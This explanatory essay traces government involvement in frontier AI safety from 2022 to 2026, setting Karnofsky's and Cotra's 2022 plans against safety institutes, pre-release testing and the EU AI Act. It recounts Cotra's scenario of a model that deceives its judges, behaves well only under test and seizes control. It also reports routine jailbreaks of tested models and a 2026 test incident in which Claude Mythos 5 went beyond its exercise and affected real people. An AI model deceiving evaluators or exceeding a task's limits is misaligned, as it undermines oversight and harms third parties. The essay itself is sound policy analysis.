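# Government Involvement in Frontier AI Safety, 2022 to 2026, Compared with the Minimal State Role Assumed in 2022

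## What the 2022 plans assumed about governments

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a few companies build nearly all of them. Since 2022, governments have taken on part of the work of preventing these models from causing severe harm. From 2023 onwards, Britain, the United States and several other countries set up institutes to test models. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed a law on frontier models in 2025. The US federal government reduced its role that same year, but in 2026 it began to review some models before release. A company accord followed in September.

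People who planned for advanced AI in 2022 included almost none of this government involvement in their plans. The fullest plans came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In his plans, an AI company does most of the safety work with help from a hypothetical monitoring body, and governments matter mainly if both fail. The premise, called the minimal state role here, is that governments do not test, regulate or direct the leading AI companies before a crisis. Karnofsky never stated it in those words. Whether later events count against it depends a good deal on what kind of premise it was.

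### Nearcasting and Cotra's Magma

A nearcast is an attempt to answer strategic questions about advanced AI by supposing that it arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. Karnofsky adapted the word from "nowcasting", giving the example of an election model that estimated who would win if people voted today, which is easier than predicting who will win on election day. He applied the same approach to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating scientific research. Nobody in 2022 knew in which decade such AI would arrive, or what the companies, laws and rivalries of that decade would look like. Assuming that these would be similar to those of 2022 let planners focus on the AI.

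Karnofsky also favored the method because he thought the cases most worth thinking through in advance were those in which transformative AI comes soon, when the world would still resemble today's and people would have the least time to react. He expected any nearcast "to look pretty silly in at least some respects" with hindsight, and he hoped planners would repeat the exercise periodically and learn from how the answers changed.

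Magma, the company at the centre of his scenario, came from *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which his colleague Ajeya Cotra published in July 2022. In it, Magma trains a single model, Alex, first to predict text and images and to imitate people working at a computer. Magma then rewards Alex for good performance on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics puzzles, software and business advice, with human judges supplying much of the reward. Cotra called this "human feedback on diverse tasks".

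Cotra's argument depends on the judges' mistakes. People sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood over an unwelcome truth, so a model that was always honest would score lower than one that deceived its judges when that earned a better rating. A model able to do frontier science would also understand how its own training worked, so it would learn to look safe in every test Magma could devise. Magma then puts huge numbers of copies to work on research, and soon its staff can no longer follow what the copies are doing. Cotra argued that seizing control would then be the surest way for Alex to secure its rewards, and that it would also serve most other goals Alex might have picked up.

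Cotra based the conclusion on three assumptions: companies race to train the most powerful models they can, the training method keeps working at larger scale, and companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She thought the assumption about the training method was plausible. She adopted the other two for the sake of discussion and said the whole story was "not my mainline picture". She expected slower progress and more division of labour among specialised models, though she put the chance of transformative AI within ten years above 5 percent.

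No regulator appears in the story. Magma's own researchers set the safety tests, and when they catch Alex misbehaving, they respond with more training. Governments appear mainly as possible competitors. Cotra expected that somebody, "perhaps an authoritarian government", would race ahead if it could, and that everyone else would feel pressure to get there first. Near the end she asked, without answering, how anyone would know when to halt or slow AI development and how they would do it. The lack of a regulator is unsurprising, because an outside inspector would be one of the countermeasures in her title, and she was asking what would happen without any.

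Karnofsky's August 2022 scenario keeps the same company, Magma, and the same training method, but Magma is no longer careless. Its leaders take the danger seriously and have good reason to believe they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma can delay deploying a given system by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor deploying something similar and less safe in the meantime. Other changes from the world of 2022 are "fairly minimal".

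Under that last condition, Karnofsky listed only assumptions about technology and economics. Neural networks might have new designs, but developers would still train them by trial and error, and researchers would still understand little of what goes on inside a model. AI would have many new commercial uses, but economic growth would stay below 30 percent a year and no AI system would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Because the list doesn't mention law or government, the scenario carries over the situation in 2022, when neither Washington nor Brussels tested frontier models before release, though nobody argued that this would continue.

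Karnofsky also assumes that Magma can delay for 6 to 24 months, either because it leads in money, algorithms or talent, or because its rivals happen to be about as cautious as it is. In aviation and medicine, by contrast, the state imposes such delays on all competitors at once by withholding approval until a product has passed its tests.

### Magma, IAIA and the place left for governments

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes Magma as choosing between two risks. If Magma deploys its systems, they may be misaligned, pursuing goals its staff never intended. If it holds back, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system instead. Magma aims to reduce the second risk without running the first, and most of the piece covers techniques for making its AI honest and correctable.

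Governments come up in passing, mostly as users of what Magma makes. Magma might build tools that companies and governments could use to watch for dangerous activity by AI systems. It might help governments design ways to monitor one another while protecting commercial secrets. It might also "partner with some appropriate government", ideally one with regulation already in place, and lend it AI systems to enforce the rules. Karnofsky added that such applications raise many concerns of their own.

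*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, also published by Karnofsky in 2022, adds a second main character, IAIA. This is an imaginary International AI Agency, whose name echoes that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and acts to censure or shut down dangerous ones. It also does jobs that suit a neutral body better than a company, such as passing safety findings between developers who do not trust each other.

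Karnofsky left IAIA's legal form open, writing that it "could range from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed international agency". A private IAIA could monitor companies only with their permission and help, while one with the standing of a regulator would have legal authority. For most of the analysis, Karnofsky assumed a flexible body with no fixed rules about which events trigger which responses. Its central tool is "informal legitimacy", which means that it has attracted excellent people, it argues its recommendations well, and governments commonly see those recommendations as something to follow by default. Official recognition could strengthen it, for instance if a legislature authorised the executive in advance to act on IAIA's formal advice. Large computing providers might also favour the organisations it endorses, which would give even a private IAIA some leverage.

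He divided the story into phases. The table below gives the tasks in each, drawing also on the summary in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*.

| Situation | Magma | IAIA | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: Magma is close to transformative AI but cannot yet trust it | Works on alignment and security, explores deals with rivals, publishes evidence about the risk | Monitors companies, promotes good safety and security practice, spreads useful findings | No task of their own |
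| Phase 2: Magma has a powerful and reliably aligned system, while less careful developers remain a threat | Deploys it for defence, improves it further, offers its alignment methods to others | Tracks and counters dangerous projects with Magma's help | Partners in deploying Magma's systems |
| Phase 1 or 2, if these measures cannot contain the danger | Supports the call for action | Recommends, authorises or orders suppression | Suppress dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide |
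| Phase 3: the risk from misaligned AI is low | Works towards broad human benefit | Same | Possibly much as today, possibly in a struggle for dominance |

Governments act on AI developers directly only in the third row, which Karnofsky headed "Drastic measures". If Magma or IAIA concludes that dangerous systems will otherwise spread, IAIA might call on governments to suppress AI development "by any means necessary", including cyberattack and a credible threat of military force. Karnofsky's precedents were nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. He saw a danger that a government might respond to the warning by deploying the most advanced AI it could before its rivals did. Whoever approached a government would therefore already need to know its officials well.

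So a state that has done nothing in particular during Phase 1 must act quickly, worldwide and with good judgement in the emergency. The analysis does not explain where that ability would come from, except to note that policy changes are easier when experts inside and outside government have worked out the details in advance.

Karnofsky used two actors, Magma and IAIA, as a simplification rather than a forecast. He wrote that he focused on them "for concreteness and simplicity", and that readers could mostly infer from them what everyone else should do. He acknowledged that IAIA was speculative and unlike any existing organisation. He also assumed that both were well-meaning and trusted each other, and called the set-up "relatively rosy". The two are a reasonable guide to what a second AI company should do, since it faces the same predicament as Magma, but a poor one for a parliament, which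 has no models to align, cannot claim to be neutral, and can compel people.

A treaty-backed IAIA, or one with a regulator's powers, is a form of state action. The minimal state role therefore describes one end of the range that Karnofsky allowed, where IAIA is private and companies let it in by choice. His detailed discussion relied on informal legitimacy, which is closer to the private version, but he never ruled out a state-backed one.

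In *Racing through a minefield*, published on 22 December, Karnofsky (2022) gave governments a larger role than he had earlier in the year. The essay described how worldwide monitoring of dangerous AI projects might come about. People first develop reasonable tests of whether a system is dangerous. The leading companies commit not to build or deploy systems that fail, and newer companies feel pressure to do the same. Eventually governments write similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties, and watch for violations at home and abroad. Governments act last, adopting standards that companies have already tried on themselves, but this is still ordinary regulation and does not require a crisis to begin.

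Karnofsky again paired a company with a monitor in *Success without dignity*, where he noted that his two "success stories" relied on a leading AI lab and a standards-and-monitoring organisation making many good choices. He argued that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if things went less well than that.

### Karnofsky's case for caution about governments

In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (24 February 2023), Karnofsky said that governments could play crucial roles in the future, but that he was "honestly nervous about most possible ways that governments could get involved" at that point. He had mainly the United States in mind.

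One reason was that people still knew very little about what the important situations would look like, so he preferred actions with limited downsides that would help in many possible futures. Governments are also "stickier" than companies, in his phrase, because they find it harder to get rid of rules and processes that have stopped making sense. A bad early rule might therefore stay in place even after the mistake behind it was recognized. He also feared that governments were much too inclined toward what he called the "competition" frame, in which the aim is to build powerful AI before other countries do, rather than the "caution" frame, in which AI may endanger everyone at once and countries should consider cooperating.

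Karnofsky acknowledged that the worry about motive also applies to companies, but a footnote in *How major governments can help with the most important century* explains why he still treated the two differently. Someone who advises an AI company is speaking to an organisation already devoted to AI, where one person can have a large effect. Someone who lobbies a government makes AI more prominent among its other concerns, but even a very influential person can hardly predict what the government will end up doing. This argument concerns how well an adviser can steer the result, and doesn't address whether governments, if persuaded to act, would do more good than companies.

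For the same reasons, he suggested that governments avoid premature action, including any increase in research to make AI more capable. He wanted them to recruit and educate officials who could weigh caution against competition, since few people in government seemed to be doing so. His main concrete proposal was that governments gather intelligence on the state of AI in other countries, partly to prevent a race set off by a false alarm. He also wanted them to fund alignment research, build good relations with leading researchers, help with information security (which they might enforce at key companies), and keep their options open for later monitoring and regulation.

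The advice to keep options open is weakest on timing. It suits a government with years to act, but in the nearcast Magma has about a year's notice and at most two more years of slack, and legislation rarely moves that fast. The preparation Karnofsky recommended partly addresses this, because officials who understand the subject and know the people involved can act sooner when they must. Even so, in his own scenario, the decision will probably fall to Magma if the government waits for clarity before drafting anything. The stickiness argument carries weight against detailed technical rules, but much less against a duty to let inspectors in, which would have been useful in almost any scenario for AI development.

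Specialist opinion was changing quickly. In July 2023, five months after Karnofsky's piece, *Frontier AI Regulation* called industry self-regulation "an important first step" and said government intervention would be needed to create standards and make companies comply. Its options included giving supervisory authorities enforcement powers and licensing frontier models. The standards it proposed began with risk assessment before deployment and outside scrutiny of how models behave. Like Karnofsky's December sketch, the paper put self-regulation first, but it treated government involvement as a current issue rather than a distant one.

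### What governments were doing in 2022

A nearcast holds present conditions fixed, and in 2022 those conditions already included some policy. The largest legislative project was the EU's draft AI Act, which the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. The member states' governments agreed their common position in the Council on 6 December 2022. Their text slightly narrowed the law's scope and its definition of an AI system, and was friendlier to business overall than the Commission's, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). The European Parliament still had to settle its position before the institutions could negotiate.

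The Council also looked ahead by adding a new title for AI systems that people can use for many different purposes. The draft's main category was high-risk AI, and a model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus is hard to classify in a scheme that sorts systems by their use. The adopted law's rules for the largest models came later. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the press release that accompanied the text, stated the aim that systems placed on the EU market and used in the Union should be safe and respect fundamental rights, which was far from a concern about takeover by an AI system.

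More than nineteen months passed between the Commission's proposal and the Council's position, and the draft was still not law. Compared with Magma's 6 to 24 months, that is a discouragingly long time for anyone who hoped governments would legislate once the danger became clear.

The United States had no comparable bill in progress. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. The department issued this binding rule without waiting for a new statute, so it could move much faster than a legislature. The rule limited a rival country's access to hardware but placed no new duty on American companies training large models at home. It weakens Karnofsky's argument by showing that governments could act on AI before a crisis, but it also supports his argument because Washington acted in the competitive spirit he feared.

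The US government relied on guidance for domestic AI developers. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles without legal force. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it completed in January 2023.

In August 2022, a careful nearcaster could have found a slow-moving European bill and some voluntary American guidance. The chip controls had not yet been announced, though they were less than six weeks away. A story that left governments out was therefore close to a description of the situation at the time.

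### Prediction, simplification or priority

The minimal state role could mean three things, and the evidence that would count against it differs in each case.

The texts give little support for reading the minimal state role as a prediction that governments would stay out until a crisis. Karnofsky wrote in the present tense for ease of storytelling and warned readers that he was leaving out his usual caveats. He also said that he felt more comfortable predicting what AI would be able to do than predicting things like the arrival of self-driving cars, which depends on how a technology meets its "regulatory and economic environment". He is therefore unlikely to have intended a firm forecast about regulation. The plans do rest on a narrower prediction, because nearcasting is most useful if the world changes little when the wait for transformative AI is short. That may be true of institutions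 that take decades to build, and four years of policy can show whether it is also true of governments' dealings with AI companies.

The premise could also be a simplification to keep the story manageable. This reading has the most direct support, in Karnofsky's remarks about convenience and simplicity. A false simplification does no harm if the conclusions hold without it. Some clearly do, since a company has to protect its models from thieves whatever the law says. Others depend more on the premise. The central decision in the scenario is when a system is safe enough to deploy, and Magma makes it alone, weighing the risk that others will be less careful. If a public authority had to give permission, Magma would no longer control that decision. If the authority could hold back every competitor at once, Magma would be under less pressure to deploy.

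Last, the premise could be read as advice that people who want to reduce the danger should work with AI companies and on standards, and approach governments sparingly. Karnofsky came close to saying this in February 2023, and this reading has the largest practical stakes. He wrote his nearcasts partly to decide which actions and grants would help. Open Philanthropy had already made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which he discussed in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *History's most important century*. Counting laws cannot settle whether the priority was right. Governments might have done a great deal and achieved little, in which case working with companies was a good use of effort. They might also have acted badly because few people who understood the risk had gone to help them. Karnofsky seems to have seen this danger too, since he suggested that governments recruit knowledgeable staff.

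### Five questions for judging the assumption

Karnofsky used IAIA to describe the work he thought someone outside Magma had to do. How much of that work real governments have taken on is a better test of these readings than the number of statutes and institutes, since a government can create many of those without affecting any decision at a company like Magma.

It matters whether governments see models before release, because IAIA was meant to monitor projects while they were still under way. An outsider who first sees a model when the public does can only report on it afterwards. Access by invitation has some value, but a private IAIA would have had that too. A government adds more when the company cannot easily refuse access and the findings arrive early enough to change the release.

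Governments impose binding duties when they require developers to assess severe risks, protect their models from theft or report accidents, with penalties if they fail. These duties are separate from showing a model to officials, which a company may do without owing them anything further. A company's published promise about its own conduct can closely resemble a binding duty, but the company may drop the promise if keeping it becomes expensive.

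Whether governments can stop or delay a model matters most in Karnofsky's scenario, because Magma's caution depends on how much time it has. A fine imposed a year after release does not give any developer more time. An order that holds back one company gives its rivals a chance to get ahead, so it also matters whether the power covers all the leading developers or only those that have agreed to it.

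Governments would also need to judge models competently. Karnofsky gave IAIA top talent because its influence rested on the quality of its advice. Cotra's argument makes competent judgment much harder. Alex, the model in that argument, behaves well in every test its makers can devise, so a government laboratory that repeated those tests with equal skill would approve it. To judge such a model, examiners would need evidence beyond how it behaves in tests, such as a view of its internal workings or of how the company trained it. Without such evidence, a government with the power to stop models could as easily block a harmless one as approve a dangerous one.

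Government rules may not cover a developer's internal use of a model or developers in other countries. When Magma "deploys" Alex in Cotra's story, it connects the copies to the internet and sets them to designing chips, robots and better AI training software for Magma itself. Because no customer needs to use the model, a law that takes effect when a developer places a product on the market could miss the whole episode, and so could a test scheduled for the week before launch. The less careful developer whom Magma fears may also live under another government. Karnofsky hoped that Magma could reduce that danger by sharing its alignment methods worldwide and deploying safe systems as a defence, but neither step compels a foreign developer to do anything. He looked to enforceable treaties and pressure from other states for that, and the pressure could range from threats of sanctions to military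 attack.

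## AI safety institutes and the first government tests of models, 2023 and 2024

To test a model before its release, a government needs staff who can do the work and a developer that is willing or obliged to hand the model over. In mid-2023 governments had little of either. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth began leading the British government's work on AI safety that June, the department in charge employed one AI researcher, as he recalled a year later in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By December 2024, British and American government staff had tested two leading models before release and published results for both.

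### Company promises and a duty to report

The first step was a set of voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. The companies promised that their own staff and outside experts would test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. This promise covered only models more powerful than the best already on the market, and the companies chose the outside experts, who did not have to be government officials. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

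President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model. Until the department wrote its own definition, the threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, more than any public model was then known to have used. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

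The government imposed this binding reporting duty before any crisis. The duty applied from training onward, so it covered models that a company might use internally and never sell. But companies only had to provide information. They did not have to let officials try the model or wait for a response before releasing it.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, which complicates Karnofsky's worry that government rules are hard to undo. A president can issue executive orders at roughly the pace of Magma's timetable, but a company has little reason to reorganise itself around a duty that the next president may cancel.

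### Bletchley, Seoul and two new institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety and agreed to an international review of the scientific evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the review, and its interim report appeared in May 2024.

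A narrower agreement at the same summit mattered more for testing. Eleven governments, counting the EU as one but not including China, agreed with the leading companies to collaborate on safety evaluations. Hogarth said this agreement led to the "real engagement" his staff then got from companies on testing before release.

Britain turned Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The same month, the United States launched its own institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as part of its response to the executive order, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024). Neither institute had the power to regulate.

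The British institute grew quickly. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, an advisory board that included Bengio and the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and plans for an office in San Francisco. It had tested one frontier model before release, which Hogarth did not name. Its first published results were for models that were already public. Some could supply knowledge useful for harm, and their safeguards failed against even basic "jailbreaks", which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The institute also gave away its testing software, Inspect, so others could run the same kinds of tests.

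The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China and Mistral of France, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework would set the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

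That is close to the route Karnofsky outlined in December 2022, except that in his version people agree on the tests before the companies make the promise. At Seoul, each company kept responsibility for setting its own thresholds and deciding whether it had crossed them. The governments there could do little more than embarrass a company that broke its word.

### The agreements of August 2024

The US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety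 improvements to the companies.

The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST announced no minimum testing period and no specific level of access, such as access to a version of the model without safeguards. It also announced no requirement that companies delay a release until testing was finished or act on the institute's suggestions. The institute did not commit to approving or certifying anything.

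The companies had their own reasons to sign, since voluntary testing by one federal laboratory was an attractive alternative to binding state rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed testing before release and said it was important "that this happens at the national level", according to SC Magazine. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the deal in the context of a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California.

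The institutes' lack of legal force also helps to explain how quickly they started work. Governments could found an institute within an existing department, hire researchers and ask companies for a model without passing a law. The British government went from one AI researcher to testing an unreleased model in well under a year, while the EU's draft AI Act was still going through the legislative process.

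### What the joint tests measured

Britain's institute had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and passed the results to the American institute, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. The two institutes then jointly tested the upgraded version, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and the results were published on 19 November. They next tested OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December, and the results were published on 18 December. Both developers saw the findings before releasing their models.

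Each institute ran its own tests on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For Sonnet, they also tested the safeguards. Some tests were questions with known answers. In others, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, ran the action it proposed on an isolated virtual computer, and added the result to the next prompt. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks, checked the results for faults and fixed them, then ran the full set.

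The American hacking test used 40 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. In the o1 evaluation, the institute gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. The table compares each new model with the best older model tested alongside it. Its figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, except for o1's 46 percent score, which comes from the technical report.

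| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% (36% in NIST's summary) | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
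| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and its best rival solved 14, a gap of 2.5 percentage points, but the standard error on such a score, calculated by the institutes' own method, is more than seven points. The result for o1 is more informative because it solved every challenge that any of the older models had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. On the British apprentice tasks, o1 did no better than the best older model, though the published figures conflict. The institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) lists both models at 46 percent, while NIST's summary lists o1 at 36 percent.

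In biology, only the American results became public. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts on most practical research questions. With specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A test without tools would have missed this ability, and someone misusing the model would very likely use such software.

Most of the public jailbreaks that the US institute tried on Sonnet worked, and the British testers found that they could routinely get round its safeguards. Anthropic released the model. The institutes noted that other companies' systems had similar weaknesses, and they warned readers of the Sonnet report not to treat its results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

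The testers acknowledged other limits too. They had the models for a limited period and spent far less on each task than it would have cost to pay a human to do it, so the scores may understate what the models could do. They expected ordinary users, with more time, to find better techniques and more ways around the safeguards. The version of o1 they received also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release and had trouble using tools, a problem the testers partly worked around.

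Still, the government contributed expertise to the o1 exercise that an AI company cannot easily call on. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking evaluation, and staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology evaluation.

In both exercises, the institutes tested what a model could do and whether its safeguards would hold against a malicious user. They did not test for the danger in Cotra's story, which is that a model might behave differently once it believed nobody was testing it.

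### The UK institute since 2024

The US institute became CAISI in 2025. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, as ministers put more weight on crime and national security. It kept testing models and growing, and says it now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The science department, DSIT, spreads that sum evenly over the four years to 2029/30, at £60 million a year. The institute therefore faces a modest cut, before inflation, over a period in which it expects models to become much more dangerous.

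Until late 2025, the AI Security Institute shared most of its results privately with government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then it had evaluated more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, was its first public account of the trends across two years of testing. Safeguards had improved since the Sonnet test, but the institute's testers could still bypass them in every system they tried, according to the news site DIGIT.

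The AI Security Institute later found models far more capable than those it had tested in 2024. In 2026 it reported that the length of hacking task a model could complete on its own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

In 2026, the AI Security Institute compared leading closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On hacking tasks, the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The comparison covers only hacking, but there the actual gap is already near or below the low end of the 6 to 24 months that Karnofsky gave Magma.

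Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an accident that the institute reported in August 2026. The institute had set Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was their normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

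The institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests. It tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reviewed how it designed its evaluations. It was able to resume most of the work by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government that tests dangerous models needs to be good at containing them as well as testing them, and in this case containment had lagged behind.

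### Access that a company or an ally can withdraw

Critics have mostly complained that the institutes get too little time for testing, see a model only if its developer agrees, and cannot stop a release. The need for the developer's agreement proved the most serious of these problems in September 2026.

Early that month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without first giving it to the UK institute. This was the first time the institute had been absent from Anthropic's pre-release testing (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners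 (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request affected Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies had launched two days before the report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had already missed Mythos 5.1 by then, so its real gap was longer. The reversal only permitted American companies to share their models again. The institute still has no legal power to make them share, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that giving it that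 power would take legislation.

METR (2026), a private nonprofit evaluator in the United States, had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, with the model's reasoning visible. It based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of staff, and ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. Ten days is not long, and an evaluator that lacks the time to produce its own figures has to rely on the company's.

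The two institutes largely agreed with their critics about short testing windows. In 2024 they wrote that more time and resources would allow firmer conclusions, and they planned more extensive tests after release. Tests after release help with later models and with repairs to the current one, but not with dangers that appear on the first day.

They had a better answer on the power to block. Hogarth argued in 2024 that premature or overly broad regulation could damage innovation, and that government first had to learn to measure the risks. A veto would have been hard to defend when the tests could not reliably distinguish the upgraded Sonnet from its rivals. Companies may also be more open with a body that cannot punish them, though the September episode suggests that their openness has limits. The argument for waiting has since weakened, because Britain now has the measuring capacity that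 Hogarth wanted to build first, but it still has no law that uses that capacity.

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee (transcribed by the MP Liam Byrne in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

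Burnham proposed four principles, not yet binding on developers, that he wants to take into Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. They are human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks by experts who might work inside the companies, and a focus on using AI for good.

### How close the institutes came to IAIA

The UK institute has more of the informal legitimacy Karnofsky imagined for IAIA than one might expect of a government directorate. Its leaders include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, evaluators abroad use its software, and a prime minister changed his public position the day after receiving its letter. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

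The institutes monitor development less closely than IAIA did. IAIA followed projects that were still under way, whereas the institutes mostly examine finished or nearly finished models that a developer has chosen to bring them. Before that examination, a company can use a model internally for months to build its successor, which was the development that most worried the institute in its November letter. The reporting duty in Order 14110, which is no longer in force, came closer to IAIA's tracking.

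The joint reports did a little of IAIA's work as a neutral go-between by publishing methods and results that any company could read. But a national institute works for one government, and the British institute also depends on companies that answer to the US government. Although it is a public body, it needed the companies' permission, as a private IAIA would have, and for a few weeks in 2026 it also needed the US government's permission.

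## The EU AI Act and its rules for the largest models

The British and American institutes began testing models without any legal power over the companies that made them. The EU took longer but gave its officials that power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a frontier model, examine the model, and call on its developer to withdraw it from the European market, and it can fine developers that refuse. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act contained no such rules for general-purpose models.

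### From product safety to general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal was to regulate AI the way the EU already regulated toys, lifts and medical devices. It listed uses of AI that could seriously harm people, such as screening job applicants or controlling borders, and required anyone selling a system for one of those uses to meet safety requirements first. It also banned a handful of uses, but the European Commission estimated at the time that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements.

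This method suits a general-purpose model badly. The member states had begun to recognise this in their common position of December 2022, agreed six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 with a version that placed duties on the developers of "foundation models" (roughly what the final law calls general-purpose models), regardless of how customers used them.

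France, Germany and Italy tried to remove those duties in November 2023, when negotiations were nearly over. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. They also worried about European developers, especially Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Supporters of binding duties replied that small European firms mostly build products on other companies' models. They argued that if the law covered only uses, those firms would be responsible for faults they could neither see nor fix.

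The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Developers of all general-purpose models would have fairly light documentation duties, and developers of the most capable models would also have safety duties. The three governments got their code, but only as a way for companies to show they were meeting binding obligations. If the governments had won outright, the EU would have had something close to the Seoul commitments of the following May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

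### The line at 10^25 operations

The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give customers enough information to build on the model safely. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

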